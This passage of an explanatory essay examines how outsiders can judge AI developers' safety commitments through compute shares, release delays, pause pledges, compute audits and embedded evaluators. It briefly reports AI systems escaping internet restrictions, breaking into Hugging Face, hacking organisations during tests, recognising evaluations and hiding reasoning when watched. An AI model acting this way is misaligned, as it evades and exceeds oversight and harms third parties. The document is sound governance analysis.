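where s is safety's share of compute. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the developer learns something just from studying the models it has deployed. The rest has diminishing returns. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and nearly tripling it, to 14.8%, speeds it up by about 36%. If that is anywhere near right, a developer's share of compute exaggerates differences in how much safety work it gets done.

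Raising safety's share of compute to 14.8% by taking the extra compute from customers would cut customers' share from 45% to about 35%. In the model, customers then lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months, because that value rises with the square root of compute (√(35.2/45) is about 0.885). If more of the safety work is done early, with the same loss to customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous case.

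Taking the compute from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays the benefits of better models. Halving capability research's share of compute postpones the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because the stock of compute keeps growing.

The developer can take the extra compute from customers or from capability research. Which causes the smaller loss depends on what happens to the research chips once the developer has finished. If customers would then get more than about 63.5% of all compute, they lose a lot from a delay, so taking the extra compute from them now causes the smaller loss. If they would get less, cutting capability research becomes worthwhile too. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking compute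 from capability research would cause the smaller loss even if customers could eventually use all the chips.

The percentage of compute a developer spends on safety doesn't show whether that compute would otherwise have gone to customers or to capability research. A developer that takes it from customers loses revenue, while one that takes it from capability research risks falling behind its rivals. The second sacrifice is probably the stronger signal, because competitive pressure makes it harder to make.

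Gan also tested what happens if the regulator fixes constant shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. This led to little loss compared with choosing the shares after finding out, as long as safety research did not also advance capabilities. When it did, the loss from a given share could be much larger or smaller than expected. In this model, uncertainty about how well safety research works is therefore a weaker excuse for refusing to commit than it first appears. Real developers face more complicated competition, since the model represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on how late any new capability can be.

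In the model, it is also better to do safety work early, because the knowledge gained reduces the danger from everything that follows. The model covers only the last part of development, so it does not apply directly to 2023. But it suggests that leaving most of the Superalignment compute until the fourth year would have produced less safety, as well as being harder to check.

### Judging from outside

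Without reliable figures for compute, outsiders often count papers and people instead. But a team can publish papers while short of compute. The Superalignment team published research in December 2023 on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, and would have looked productive to anyone tracking publications. Kahn's source, however, said that a lack of compute was holding back the team's more ambitious ideas.

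Papers have an advantage over compute because a developer can't take them back. Other developers can also use the results, and independent researchers can judge their quality. This makes reading the papers a form of inspection. Counting papers discards most of that information and rewards anyone who splits one result into three articles. It also penalizes a developer that keeps some findings private for security reasons.

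The number of safety staff at a developer depends on which employees are included. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under a new vice president in July 2026, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

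A merger like this could give safety researchers more influence over how models are built, or it could mean that they now spend their time helping to build them. OpenAI says that safety work should be tightly integrated with development. If the merger achieved that, the number of people on safety teams could fall while the amount of safety work rose. A company could just as easily raise the number without doing more safety work, by renaming a product-testing team as a safety team.

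A developer can reassign its safety staff as quickly as its compute, but some of them will resign, and outsiders can see them go. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and outsiders learned more from that than they would have from any headcount. Departures are still a noisy measure, because people also leave for better offers, and some may stay because they have shares they cannot yet sell.

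Indexes are meant to combine many such clues. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index, in which experts grade developers using public information and companies' answers to a survey. An index like this shows which developers have published nothing, but it is a weaker guide to spending because its graders depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. A panel grading OpenAI's public commitments in the autumn of 2023 would have had good reason to give the company credit for the 20% commitment.

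A grade can also become less accurate as more people rely on it, as search rankings did when site owners learned to adjust their pages. Writing a thorough safety policy is much cheaper for a large company with experienced policy staff than for a small one, regardless of what either does in practice. Graders can limit the damage by giving less weight to documents and more to evidence that would be expensive to fake.

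### Who rewards a developer for being believed

All of these signals depend on somebody treating a developer better for being careful. Customers are the most obvious candidates, but they may not pay for much of the benefit of that care.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes damage the agencies' reputations, so the supplier gains from safety only by charging the agencies more for access. The supplier tends to invest too little in safety because it gets only part of the value that the investment creates.

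A simplified example shows why. Suppose extra safety training would cost the supplier $8 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. If the supplier receives half the savings through higher fees, it collects $5 million and loses $3 million overall, so it does not do the training, even though the training would save $2 million more than it costs. The agencies can also train the model themselves, and Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes them to spend more on this than would maximize the industry's profits. But each agency's training helps only its own customers.

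In this model, the agencies can see how much the supplier has invested. If they couldn't, they would have no reason to pay extra, and the supplier would gain nothing from the training unless it could prove the training had taken place. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors. A catastrophe would harm many people who never bought anything from the developer and so cannot reward it for being careful.

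Prospective employees may be a better audience for this signal. Once hired, a researcher who cares about safety can see whether the developer is serious about it, and leave if it is not. A careless developer can attract such researchers with an impressive announcement but will have trouble keeping them, so a careful developer gains more from their goodwill. OpenAI's exit agreements weakened the signal, because former employees who warned others could have lost their shares.

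Regulators can give careless developers a stronger incentive than careful ones to appear safe. Suppose a regulator exempts trusted developers from a strict inspection. A careful developer would have passed anyway, so the exemption saves it perhaps $10 million in staff time. A careless one would have failed and had to spend $100 million fixing the problems, so it would gain ten times as much from looking careful. It would outspend the careful developer on any signal that cost both the same. The regulator would do better to offer trusted developers a benefit that careless ones would value less, such as early advice on how to pass the inspection.

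## Delayed and withheld AI models as a signal

A developer that delays a finished model cannot recover the lost time, whereas it can move chips and staff from safety research back to other work. In 2023, CSET interpreted the delayed release of Anthropic's first Claude model as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic had given up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by mid-2022 and kept it for internal research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

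Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her that the brief seemed to criticize OpenAI's approach to safety while praising Anthropic's. Toner defended it as academic analysis. A few weeks later, she and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board. The brief was only one of several things they disagreed about, but Altman evidently thought that outsiders would take its comparison of the two companies seriously.

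As with the watch whose price crashed, the delay is evidence about Anthropic only to the extent that the company expected to lose by it. Few people in 2022 foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be, so Anthropic probably gave up a much larger lead than it realized. Anthropic was also a young company with limited compute, and it might have struggled to serve a popular product. Its plans and revenue forecasts from before November 2022 would show whether the model was ready and what the company thought it was sacrificing.

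### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay is the profit the developer loses each week, multiplied by the number of weeks, plus whatever it loses by letting rivals catch up:

C = m·w + L.

Here m is the margin the new model would have added each week, after the cost of running it, and w is the number of weeks. L is the value of the lost lead, including customers who switch to a rival and stay.

Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering gives some idea of what new models earn. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of that revenue depends on how much customers use the models. A customer who would have used a better model in November will not usually buy twice as much in January if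 its release is delayed until then. But the 80% figure overstates the cost of a delay, because many customers would have kept using an older Claude, and only the extra sales from the new model count towards m.

This illustration uses Anthropic's accounts, but the effect of the new model is invented. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose a new model would raise that by 10%, or $129 million a week. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing costs took 55% of revenue in the first half of the year. If they took the same share of the extra revenue, m would be about $58 million a week, and a six-week delay would cost about $350 million in lost margin. If customers who account for 1% of revenue also moved to a rival for a year, L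 would add another $300 million. Some of the computing costs presumably went on training, so the real margin on extra sales is probably higher.

A delay costs much less if the model isn't ready. If engineers need four more weeks to finish it, a six-week delay costs only two weeks' margin, or $116 million. If they need all six, the delay costs nothing, and the developer can still say it waited for safety reasons. In 2024, Anthropic dropped its planned release date for Claude Opus 3.5 and said only that the model would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* treated this as part of an industry-wide pattern of delays and disappointing results. Outsiders would have seen much the same thing if Anthropic had been holding back a finished model.

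Anyone can see that a model has not been released, but recognising a delay also requires knowing when it would otherwise have been released. A delay in training is even harder to observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

### Other reasons to wait

Developers also delay models for reasons that have little to do with caution. Each reason should leave different evidence.

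| Reason for the delay | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Security failure | The delay follows a break-in or leak and ends when the developer has fixed the fault |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers or regulators had raised the risk, and the developer holds back only where someone could sue it |
| Scarce compute | Customers already face usage limits, and the release follows the arrival of new chips |
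| Publicity | The announcement coincides with a share sale or fundraising, and nobody had set an earlier date |
| Unfinished product | Internal tests show ordinary faults, and the model changes a great deal before release |
| Caution | The model was ready, the developer named a safety condition in advance, and it waited for that condition even as rivals released theirs |

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in important software. It said the model was too good at finding and exploiting such flaws for a general release. Restricting access costs less than withholding a model altogether, because the selected customers can still pay for it and the announcement advertises the company's abilities. Scarce compute is a plausible alternative explanation, since demand for Anthropic's compute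 already exceeded supply. If compute was the obstacle, Anthropic would be expected to widen access when it got more chips, whereas a company worried about misuse would wait for better safeguards even with chips to spare. Legal exposure is harder to separate from caution, because a company that fears lawsuits over hacking would also wait for better safeguards.

OpenAI's pauses in training followed security failures. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that the company found its new model, Astra, to be extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. That pause came in August 2026, only weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company paused training again in September, after an agent got around its restrictions on internet access, as the Press Trust of India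 reported. Rodriguez calls the August pause expensive and admirable. But because it came so soon after the break-in, fear of legal bills could explain it, as with OpenAI's new monitoring.

OpenAI's later decision to release Astra is more informative. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI wanted to secure its systems than that it would hold back a product because of unresolved doubts. Records of how OpenAI used the chips during the pause would also help, since a company short of compute might have wanted them for something else.

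Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Publicity seems an unlikely motive, because a story about a model that exceeds its instructions does little for sales. But such a model may also be unfinished and expose its maker to lawsuits. Withholding it was a real sacrifice if it misbehaved only in situations customers would hardly ever meet, but OpenAI had little to lose by waiting if the model often disrupted ordinary work. OpenAI's test results would show which is closer to the truth. The sacrifice was also smaller if OpenAI continued to use the model internally, because it then kept part of the benefit.

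### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had also postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak.

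Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve did the year before. Meanwhile, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Anthropic's rival Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

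But Anthropic's researchers can go on testing ideas and improving existing models during the delay. Customers also continued to get new products. On 9 November, Anthropic had announced two updated models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. This suggests that Anthropic gave up much less of its technical lead than a six-week delay implies. The estimate does not cover lost sales, and the next Claude could still reach customers six weeks late.

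A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and now needed its chips for the later stages, which would make the "delay" part of a normal cycle. A training schedule from before the decision could settle this, as could the usual gap between Anthropic's pretraining runs. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake delay. This is somewhat reassuring, but staff would need to know the original plan and feel free to talk.

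Delaying a model for security work is ambiguous evidence of caution. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This makes it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a dangerous model, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so a developer careless about safety might have delayed for the same reason. Work on the model's alignment is better evidence of caution. Legal exposure may also have played a part, since Anthropic had disclosed in July that its systems had hacked three organisations during tests.

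The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so readers may suspect it was made for publicity. But according to The Indian Express, the company's prospectus had already disclosed on 26 October that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. If this was the same delay, investors could learn of it before they bought shares. A statement in a prospectus is also better evidence than one in an essay, because the law penalises companies that mislead investors.

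Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. But one day's price also reflects other news, and some investors may have remembered the October disclosure.

Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious. Outsiders who count every delay as a sacrifice will therefore give Anthropic too much credit.

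### A two-week wait before internal use

Amodei also announced that when a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to help develop its successors. Safety work is exempt. The delay is meant to give people time to study each model before it speeds up work on the next one.

This rule could be a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay, because the company would make it again with each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. However, Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, which it could end before making most of that sacrifice.

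This delay, too, could have less flattering explanations. A new model may need two weeks of debugging before researchers can rely on it, or the company may not have enough chips to run it widely at first. Records of how soon researchers began using earlier models would help show how much delay the rule adds. If they usually started after ten days, it adds only four. If the company introduced the rule after a dangerous fault in an earlier model, the rule would look more like a response to a security failure. If the company meant the rule mainly as publicity, it would probably grant many exceptions or define "advances the frontier" so narrowly that few models qualify.

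### Shaping the rules

Amodei's essay also asks Congress to regulate frontier AI, with a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days instead of Anthropic's 14. Some critics think Anthropic is accepting a modest cost now to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Freedom Bunker summarizes the argument of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that such rules would let incumbents write the law and "close the club behind them". The New Indian Express, discussing a September essay in which Amodei first called for a slowdown, cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. Amodei expected the charge, and wrote in *We Must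 Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture.

A costly delay shows that a developer wants something badly, but it may not show whether the developer wants safety or something else, such as a favorable law. Suppose a delay costs $350 million, and a particular law would be worth $50 billion to the developer. If the delay raises the chance of that law by one percentage point, the expected gain is $500 million, so even a developer with no interest in safety would expect to profit from the delay.

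The proposals themselves are more revealing, but the evidence they provide is mixed. A waiting period that applies only to models with much greater capabilities would mainly slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. An incumbent seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for either. On the other hand, mandatory testing and audits have fixed costs that a large company can bear more easily. The September essay also proposed an antitrust exemption so that developers could agree to limit their progress. Such an agreement might prevent an accident, but it would also spare the developers an expensive race. Observers could learn more from how Anthropic lobbies on the details, such as whether it supports exemptions for small developers and opposes exemptions that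 would benefit itself.

### Promises to pause

A past delay is a sunk cost, but a promise to delay in future costs nothing until the developer has to keep it. Anthropic's best-known promises of this kind are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. The company has changed the terms more than once. In the first version, Anthropic promised to define a fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the full definition it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete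 replied that the original commitment had also included detailed tests for warning signs.

A revision in February 2026 went much further and dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

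Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would do little good. But the old pledge was informative because it applied even with a rival close behind, when pausing would hurt the developer most. The new one applies only when pausing would do the developer relatively little harm. Amodei himself says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so that condition may seldom hold.

OpenAI has a similar escape clause. According to Rodriguez, it said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer has such a clause, one careless company can free all the others from their promises.

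After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training unilaterally, so a company can wait without having promised to. But nobody could have predicted that delay from the February policy, and the delay does not commit Anthropic to another. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory, and that it would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds, which makes it very hard for anyone to show that it has broken its word.

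### When rivals distrust a warning

Delays would do more good if they persuaded other developers to wait too. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, explains why this may not happen. It models two competing developers, each with a private warning system. Each developer decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If one developer suspects the other of exaggerating the danger to slow it down, even good evidence may not lead to joint action.

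The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which developers wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of two developers 100, and a safety project that prevents one costs 10. If both were sure to act together, each would start once the risk passed 10%. But a developer that acts alone also loses a lead worth 30, so it waits until the risk passes 40%. If they are warned that the risk is 25%, neither acts, although both would be better off if both did.

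The second result is that a developer can damage trust by disclosing only its most alarming evidence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and a test flags half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones. If the developer announces one test in advance and it flags the model, the rival should raise its estimate to about 56%. If the developer may have run ten independent tests and mentioned only one that flagged the model, the rival should raise its estimate to only about 28%, because ten tests would flag about two thirds of safe models at least once.

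A developer that delays its own model gives up some progress, which makes its warning more believable. But its rival will compare that loss with what the developer would gain if the rival slowed down too. A delay that sets the developer back two or three days is weak support for a warning if heeding it would set a competitor back months. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

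## Checking and enforcing AI developers' safety commitments

A rival or regulator who can check a developer's promise doesn't have to trust the developer's motives. Suppose a developer promises that 10% of its compute will go to safety research. To make the promise hard to fake, the developer must define what counts as safety research and what total the 10% is taken from, keep records of how it uses its chips, let an outsider check them, and publish the result. It must also lose something valuable if it falls short. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge specified a percentage but no yearly schedule, outside check or penalty.

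### What to count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting the cost and compute used to develop a model. They are meant to be practical and hard to game, without discouraging responsible risk management. A law could discourage it by applying only to developers above a certain amount of compute and counting safety tests toward the total, because a developer could then escape the law by testing less. A developer that has pledged to invest in safety may instead be tempted to count too much of its work as safety work.

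The choice of denominator can change the figure just as much. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of the accounts a developer might publish. About 64% of its compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, and 4% to research that does little for capabilities. Another 7% is idle. The research that does little for capabilities is 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute (4 out of 68). If the developer also counts the misuse classifiers, it can report 8% of all compute. All three figures are accurate, so a pledge of "10% of compute" means little until the developer specifies which uses count towards it and whether the total is all compute or only research compute.

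### Dean and Larsen's compute accounts

In a proposal for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen call for developers to slow down by moving compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work. They also want outsiders to be able to confirm the shift. Outsiders could use the same accounts to check a pledge on safety spending.

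The developer logs every workload, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. An entry for a research job also names its owner, its code and data, and any other jobs it started. An entry for a monitoring job names the workload it monitors. An auditor can then trace a chip-hour to a particular piece of work, which is impossible if the developer reports only a single company-wide percentage.

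Next, the developer converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, so that it cannot meet its pledge by giving safety research its oldest chips.

AI systems and human reviewers then classify each workload. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. This strict rule suits anyone reading the accounts as a signal, because it keeps safety research that pays for itself out of the safety category. But it also excludes some valuable safety work, and a developer judged only by what remains in that category would have a reason to neglect the excluded work. Dean and Larsen admit that the line is hard to draw and that there are many edge cases.

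Finally, the developer publishes its accounts, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies them. The report would include the conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be selected.

If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged to mislabelled projects, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45% with one sample and about 95% over five independent samples. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

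### How accurate an audit must be

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to misreport. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. In the blog post version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" and had chosen to publish quickly.

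How useful such an audit would be for a safety pledge depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is 6% of the reported figure, an auditor would measure a true 10% as between 9.4% and 10.6%, which is easily precise enough. If it means six percentage points of all compute, the auditor could distinguish a developer that spends 20% on safety from one that spends 2%, but not one that spends 10% from one that spends 6%. A six-point error matters much less for Dean and Larsen's purpose, because in their example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%.

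Suppose the auditor's figure is equally likely to fall anywhere within six points of the truth, and the developer has pledged 10%. The table shows how often the developer would lose its forfeit under two possible rules.

| True share spent on safety | Loses if measured below 10% | Loses if measured below 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% of the time | 67% |
| 6% | 83% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 16% | 0% | 0% |

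Under the first rule, an honest developer that spends exactly 10% loses the forfeit half the time, and it would have to spend 16% to be safe. Under the second, an honest developer never loses the forfeit, but one that spends only 6% usually goes unpunished. By the forfeit condition, deterrence depends on the gap between the chance of catching a cheat and the chance of punishing an honest developer. For a developer tempted to spend 6%, that gap is about 33 points under either rule, so the forfeit must be about three times what the developer gains by cheating. The second, more lenient rule is better because it deters cheating equally well without punishing honest developers.

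Repeated audits would help if the errors were random. Averaging 26 fortnightly reports would then cut a typical error to about a fifth of its size, which is enough to distinguish 10% from 6%. Averaging would not reduce the error from counting the same doubtful project as safety research every time.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors must check both that the compute they can see is used as the developer claims and that no compute is hidden from them. Suppose the log shows 100,000 chip-hours, of which 10,000 went to safety. If the company used another 50,000 hours that never entered the log, the true share is 6.7% rather than 10%, and reading the log would not reveal this. Auditors therefore need an inventory of chips as well as a record of their use. Lifland, who rates his own confidence as medium, argues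 that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development depends on this kind of check, because a developer could otherwise break its promises on unmonitored compute.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators of safety research need to see the models and talk to the people building them, whereas financial auditors can work from records. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that leading developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called the proposal a great idea and said OpenAI would follow.

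Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR a month later, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

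METR had already checked Anthropic's work in October 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's argument that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report with and without redactions, which let METR judge whether the redactions would mislead a reader. But Anthropic still chose the subject of the report, whereas an evaluator with a laptop and an office can look for problems the company has not written about.

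Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three levels of access, and METR is at the highest. At the lowest, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level while it reviews what Anthropic's August risk report said about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. A developer's statement that it "works with independent evaluators" could therefore describe any of these arrangements.

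On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls or the alignment of their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

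OpenAI gives Apollo access only to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

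thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under a later agreement, the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. An evaluator whose host chooses the questions, dates and interviewees can still discover a great deal, but its silence on other matters tells outsiders very little.

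Even full access might not make detection likely. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, and he expected six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Another security specialist quoted in the article called the access "the best news I've seen all week".

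An investigation can involve an enormous amount of evidence. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, the AI agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to read them and still had doubts about whether the AI had read them correctly. METR also had to ask OpenAI several times to raise the limit on how much text it could process, so the company under investigation controlled how fast METR could work.

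### Independence and secrecy

The prospect of future fees can keep an auditor honest, as future sales do a paint-maker, but it may instead discourage the auditor from reporting problems. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $20 million a year and usually keeps its auditors for ten years. An auditor who publishes an embarrassing finding in the first year may lose $180 million in later fees. If a regulator instead chose the auditor and paid it from a fund to which all developers contributed, the auditor would have more to lose by missing a problem than by reporting one.

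Developers currently choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, which removes the most obvious conflicts of interest. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had since become more open.

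No common standard yet settles these questions. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose the limits on their access. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside leading developers. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) raises the questions of who would license the auditors and who would pay them. Bogen, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in a co-written paper that developers could capture their auditors or use audit rules to keep competitors out. She also says that outside testers alone cannot change a company's behaviour. Under the forfeit condition, a high chance of detection has no effect if a developer that is caught faces no consequences.

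Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals. Anthropic also describes information about compute as commercially sensitive, and checking safety spending requires that information. Publishing the share of compute used for safety, instead of totals, would solve part of the problem. For example, a developer could report that safety research received 10.3% of its compute without revealing how many chips it has, and an auditor who has seen the total could confirm the figure. Rivals might still be able to work out from fortnightly shares when a big training run began, so a developer could reasonably ask to publish a few months late.

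The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to redact, and that the reasons and any serious disagreement be recorded publicly. The record matters because readers can draw a conclusion from a redaction only if they know about it, and even then the reason could be a real security concern.

### Rewards for insiders

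Employees sometimes know things that an auditor would take months to find. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues for paying people to report false claims. He wants developers and governments to be able to show that their AI is not a significant danger to others. He thinks those who cannot tell whether their competitors are being careful will neglect safety to avoid falling behind.

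Brundage suggests several ways companies could provide evidence for their claims without revealing secrets. Neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence for it. Regulators could require every company to disclose the same facts, so that no company is at a disadvantage for disclosing them alone. Rivals could also exchange information gradually, with each disclosure depending on the previous one. He finds arms control encouraging, because inspectors visit nuclear sites and chemical factories under rules designed to protect other secrets. But he also mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which showed that outsiders can struggle to verify even a car's emissions.

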